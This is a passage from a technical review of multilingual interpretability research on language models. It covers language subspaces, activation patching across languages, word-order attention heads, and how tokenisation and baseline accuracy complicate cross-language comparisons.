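If a model reasons in much the same way in every language, information about the language might interfere with the reasoning. Earlier work reported that weakening a language subspace in the middle layers and strengthening it near the output improved answers to math problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a subspace encodes the language and whether editing it helps.

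They built the subspace from 7,500 mathematical problems in 11 languages, using either the average activation for each language or the differences between translations of the same problem. If $v$ is the difference between the activations for one problem in two languages, and the columns of $U$ are the directions of the subspace, the share of the difference that it captures is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert U^\top v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

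On a separate set of 250 school problems, ten directions captured only 24% to 46% of the difference at the middle layers where capture was lowest. Removing those ten directions still left information about the language in other directions. A classifier trained on the original activations often failed on the edited ones, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

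Punglia and colleagues then edited the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it read each problem, and let it write its answer without further edits. Besides ordinary accuracy, they measured joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the problem:

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is in the right language}]$$

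The difference between the two measures is the share of answers that are correct but in the wrong language. Of the 37 edits they tried, the table shows the one with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest joint accuracy:

| Edit | Accuracy | In the right language | Joint accuracy | Correct, wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% | 0.18% |
| Ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% | 11.93% |
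| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% | 0.25% |

The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by nearly 3 points but lowered joint accuracy by almost 9, so a user who asks a question in Thai and needs an answer in Thai would be worse off. The one-direction edit improved joint accuracy by 1.60 points, but Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems on which they measured the gain, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

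They suspected that such gains come from moving the model into English or Chinese, where it reasons better. To test this without editing activations, they left each problem in its own language but translated the worked examples and the answer cue. English examples raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 64.71 points. Chinese examples raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered that share by 95.45 points. A change of language alone can produce a gain of this size, but this doesn't prove that the ten-direction edit works the same way.

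The language of the answer can also be partly separated from the language of the examples. With English examples and an instruction to answer in the problem's language, the model GLM-Z1 reached 74.62% accuracy and used the right language 97.02% of the time. With examples in the problem's language and no such instruction, it reached 70.76% accuracy and used the right language 94.53% of the time.

### Inserting English activations into other languages

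If languages share an intermediate representation, an English activation should be usable in an Italian run. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The answer letters were the same in every language. They copied the activation near the end of the English prompt into the other-language run, one layer at a time.

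The model had made this kind of error on 148 Italian reading-comprehension questions. Replacing the second-to-last token's activation at layer 14 with the one from the matching English question corrected 68.9% of them. Part of this effect could come from the English activation carrying the answer letter, such as "B". As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues inserted activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At layer 14, activations from matching questions corrected 41.2 percentage points more of the errors than those from unrelated questions. Matching questions had a similar advantage for other languages in a few middle layers.

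The later layers can evidently use content from an English run to answer an Italian question. This is evidence of shared use, but it doesn't identify a shared subspace because the experiment replaced whole vectors. The result also doesn't show why the Italian run failed, since the English activation may already contain the content of the right option, and inserting that should help wherever the original error arose. Activations from a correct Spanish run might work equally well, but the study inserted only English ones.

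Ravisankar and colleagues also compared the geometry of the two runs. They counted a question as aligned if its English version was more similar to its translation than to mismatched text. In 30 of 33 comparisons, questions answered correctly in both languages were aligned more often than those answered correctly only in English, but only eight of these differences were significant. The link between similarity and success was much less clear than the effect of the patches.

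### Similar geometry and shared use

Activations can look different across languages even when the model uses part of them in the same way. *Separating Syntax from Language* found one attention head in Llama 3 8B and one in Aya Expanse, another multilingual model, that strongly influence word order in translation. Replacing such a head's output with its average from another target language shifted predictions more when the two languages had different word orders, but hardly changed the output language. The effect was small, as expected from replacing a single head, and less regular in Aya Expanse. Yet the heads' average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders.

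An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a head's average output has three coordinates, and later layers use only the third, which is +1 for noun first and −1 for adjective first:

| Target language | Average output |
|---|---|
| French | (5, 0, 1) |
| Vietnamese | (0, 5, 1) |
| Dutch | (4, 3, −1) |

The French output has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the Dutch output but only 0.04 with the Vietnamese one, because the first two coordinates dominate the comparison. Yet replacing the French output with the Vietnamese one leaves the word order unchanged, while replacing it with the Dutch one reverses the word order. Conversely, two languages could have nearly identical outputs and differ only in the small part that later layers use.

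Similarity alone is hard to interpret, as hybrid-attention models show. These models replace most ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size and so handle long texts more efficiently. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares activations for English sentences with those for their translations into 13 languages. Its similarity measure softly matches every token in one sentence with every token in the other, so the sentences can differ in length.

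Compared with the surrounding layers, the first full-attention layer had unusually similar outputs across languages in Qwen3.5, OLMo-Hybrid and Granite-H, but unusually dissimilar ones in Ring and Ling-2.6-flash. Something changes at this layer in all five models, but the similarity scores don't show what the layer does. If high similarity indicates a shared mechanism, the layer unites languages in some models and separates them in others. Alternatively, it may do similar work in all five but add different amounts of language-specific information. Removing its output or exchanging it across languages would help distinguish these explanations.

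Across models, greater similarity didn't go with greater ability either. The hybrid models Granite-H and Qwen3.5 had less similar activations across languages than their counterparts without recurrent layers, Granite-H in all 13 languages and Qwen3.5 in ten. But the hybrid models were generally stronger, and Bandarkar and colleagues found no consistent difference between hybrids and their counterparts in how well they carried their English ability over to other languages. Most of the pairs also differed in training or release date, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

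### Tokens, training data and baseline accuracy

Languages can appear to use different subspaces because the measurements work less well in some of them. Tokenisation is one reason for this difference in measurement quality. Qwen3.5 needs 2.6 times as many tokens for a text in Yoruba as for the same text in English, and OLMo needs about ten times as many for some languages in non-Latin scripts. When a word is split into several tokens, its grammatical number or meaning may be spread over several positions, so an edit at one position changes less of it. Tang and colleagues avoided this by using only French and Spanish words that are single tokens, but this favours common words in well-represented languages.

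A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes an answer in a language that takes many tokens to write. In the experiment by Punglia and colleagues, the unedited model reached the 512-token limit in 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali ones. Switching to English could raise accuracy on these questions simply because more answers fit within the limit.

Baseline accuracy also differs between languages. On the reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.3% in English, 69.3% in Italian and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. When the model makes more errors in a language, the English patches have more to correct, and the mix of easy and hard questions is probably different. Boguraev and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their models scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and they used only sentences that the model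 handled correctly for training.

The directions themselves may be less reliable in some languages. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, examined this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they used 100 pairs of short messages, one pleased and one annoyed, covering 25 topics. They chose a layer using ten topics, then repeatedly split the other 15 into two groups and computed the difference of means in each. The cosine similarity between the two directions shows whether a new sample would give nearly the same result. Across four models, using the last token of each message:

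| Language | Tokens per word | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 0.74–0.87 |
| Hausa | 1.78–2.03 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Yoruba | 2.57–2.95 | 0.10–0.40 |

The models represented sentiment in Yoruba, since classifiers could predict it better than chance. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the classifier was right 62.5% of the time, even though the two samples' directions had a similarity of only 0.10. High agreement can also be misleading. In one Yoruba test that averaged activations over all tokens, agreement was 0.94, but the direction almost exactly matched sentence length.

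An unreliable direction will look different from its English counterpart even if the true directions are identical. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the agreements between half-samples in two languages, a standard correction for measurement error gives the expected similarity of the directions from the full samples:

$$h = \sqrt{g(r_1)\,g(r_2)}, \qquad g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

With an agreement of 0.80 in English and 0.20 in Yoruba, $h$ is about 0.54, whereas the expected agreement between two full English samples is 0.89. If English and Yoruba had a measured agreement of 0.54, noise alone could explain the gap, so the lower value would not show that the languages represent sentiment differently. Said and colleagues used this correction to compare texts from different sources within a language, and warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

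Yoruba words are split into more tokens than English words, but Yoruba also differs from English in its grammar and in how much of it was in the models' training data. Three languages are too few to tell which of these differences makes directions unreliable. Different people wrote about different topics, so some of the variation between topics may come from differences between writers.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

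Texts compared across languages should have the same content, but translation can introduce differences. In Hausa and Yoruba, Said and colleagues found a median similarity of only 0.34 between sentiment directions from native texts and those from human translations of English messages. Noise explains part of this, but a comparison based only on translations may reveal little about how a model handles text that native speakers write. Using both kinds of text would show how the model's handling of them differs.

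The number of examples, the point in the sentence and the size of the edit should also match across languages. Where words have different numbers of tokens, researchers can average over the whole word, as Boguraev and colleagues did for phrases. The model needs enough tokens to finish its answers in each language, and the scoring should require the right language. Researchers should use prompts that the model answers correctly in every language compared, unless they are studying the errors.

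Even then, each language needs its own baseline. Suppose a study trains a direction in English and another in Swahili, then measures how often each changes the answer as predicted:

| Direction | Tested in English | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in English | 80% | 30% |
| Trained in Swahili | 60% | 33% |
| Random | 5% | 20% |

In this invented example, raw percentages hide what appears to be substantial sharing between English and Swahili. The English direction's effect falls from 80% in English to 30% in Swahili, but Swahili's own direction reaches only 33% there, and a random one reaches 20%. Above the random baseline, the English direction achieves 10 of the possible 13 points in Swahili, or 77%, and the Swahili direction achieves 55 of the possible 75 in English, or 73%.

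Researchers can't equalise training data in an existing model. They can check whether the amount of data predicts transfer, but it tends to vary with tokenisation and baseline accuracy. Separating these causes would require training several models on the same languages while changing only the amount of text or the tokeniser, then repeating the cross-language edits in each.
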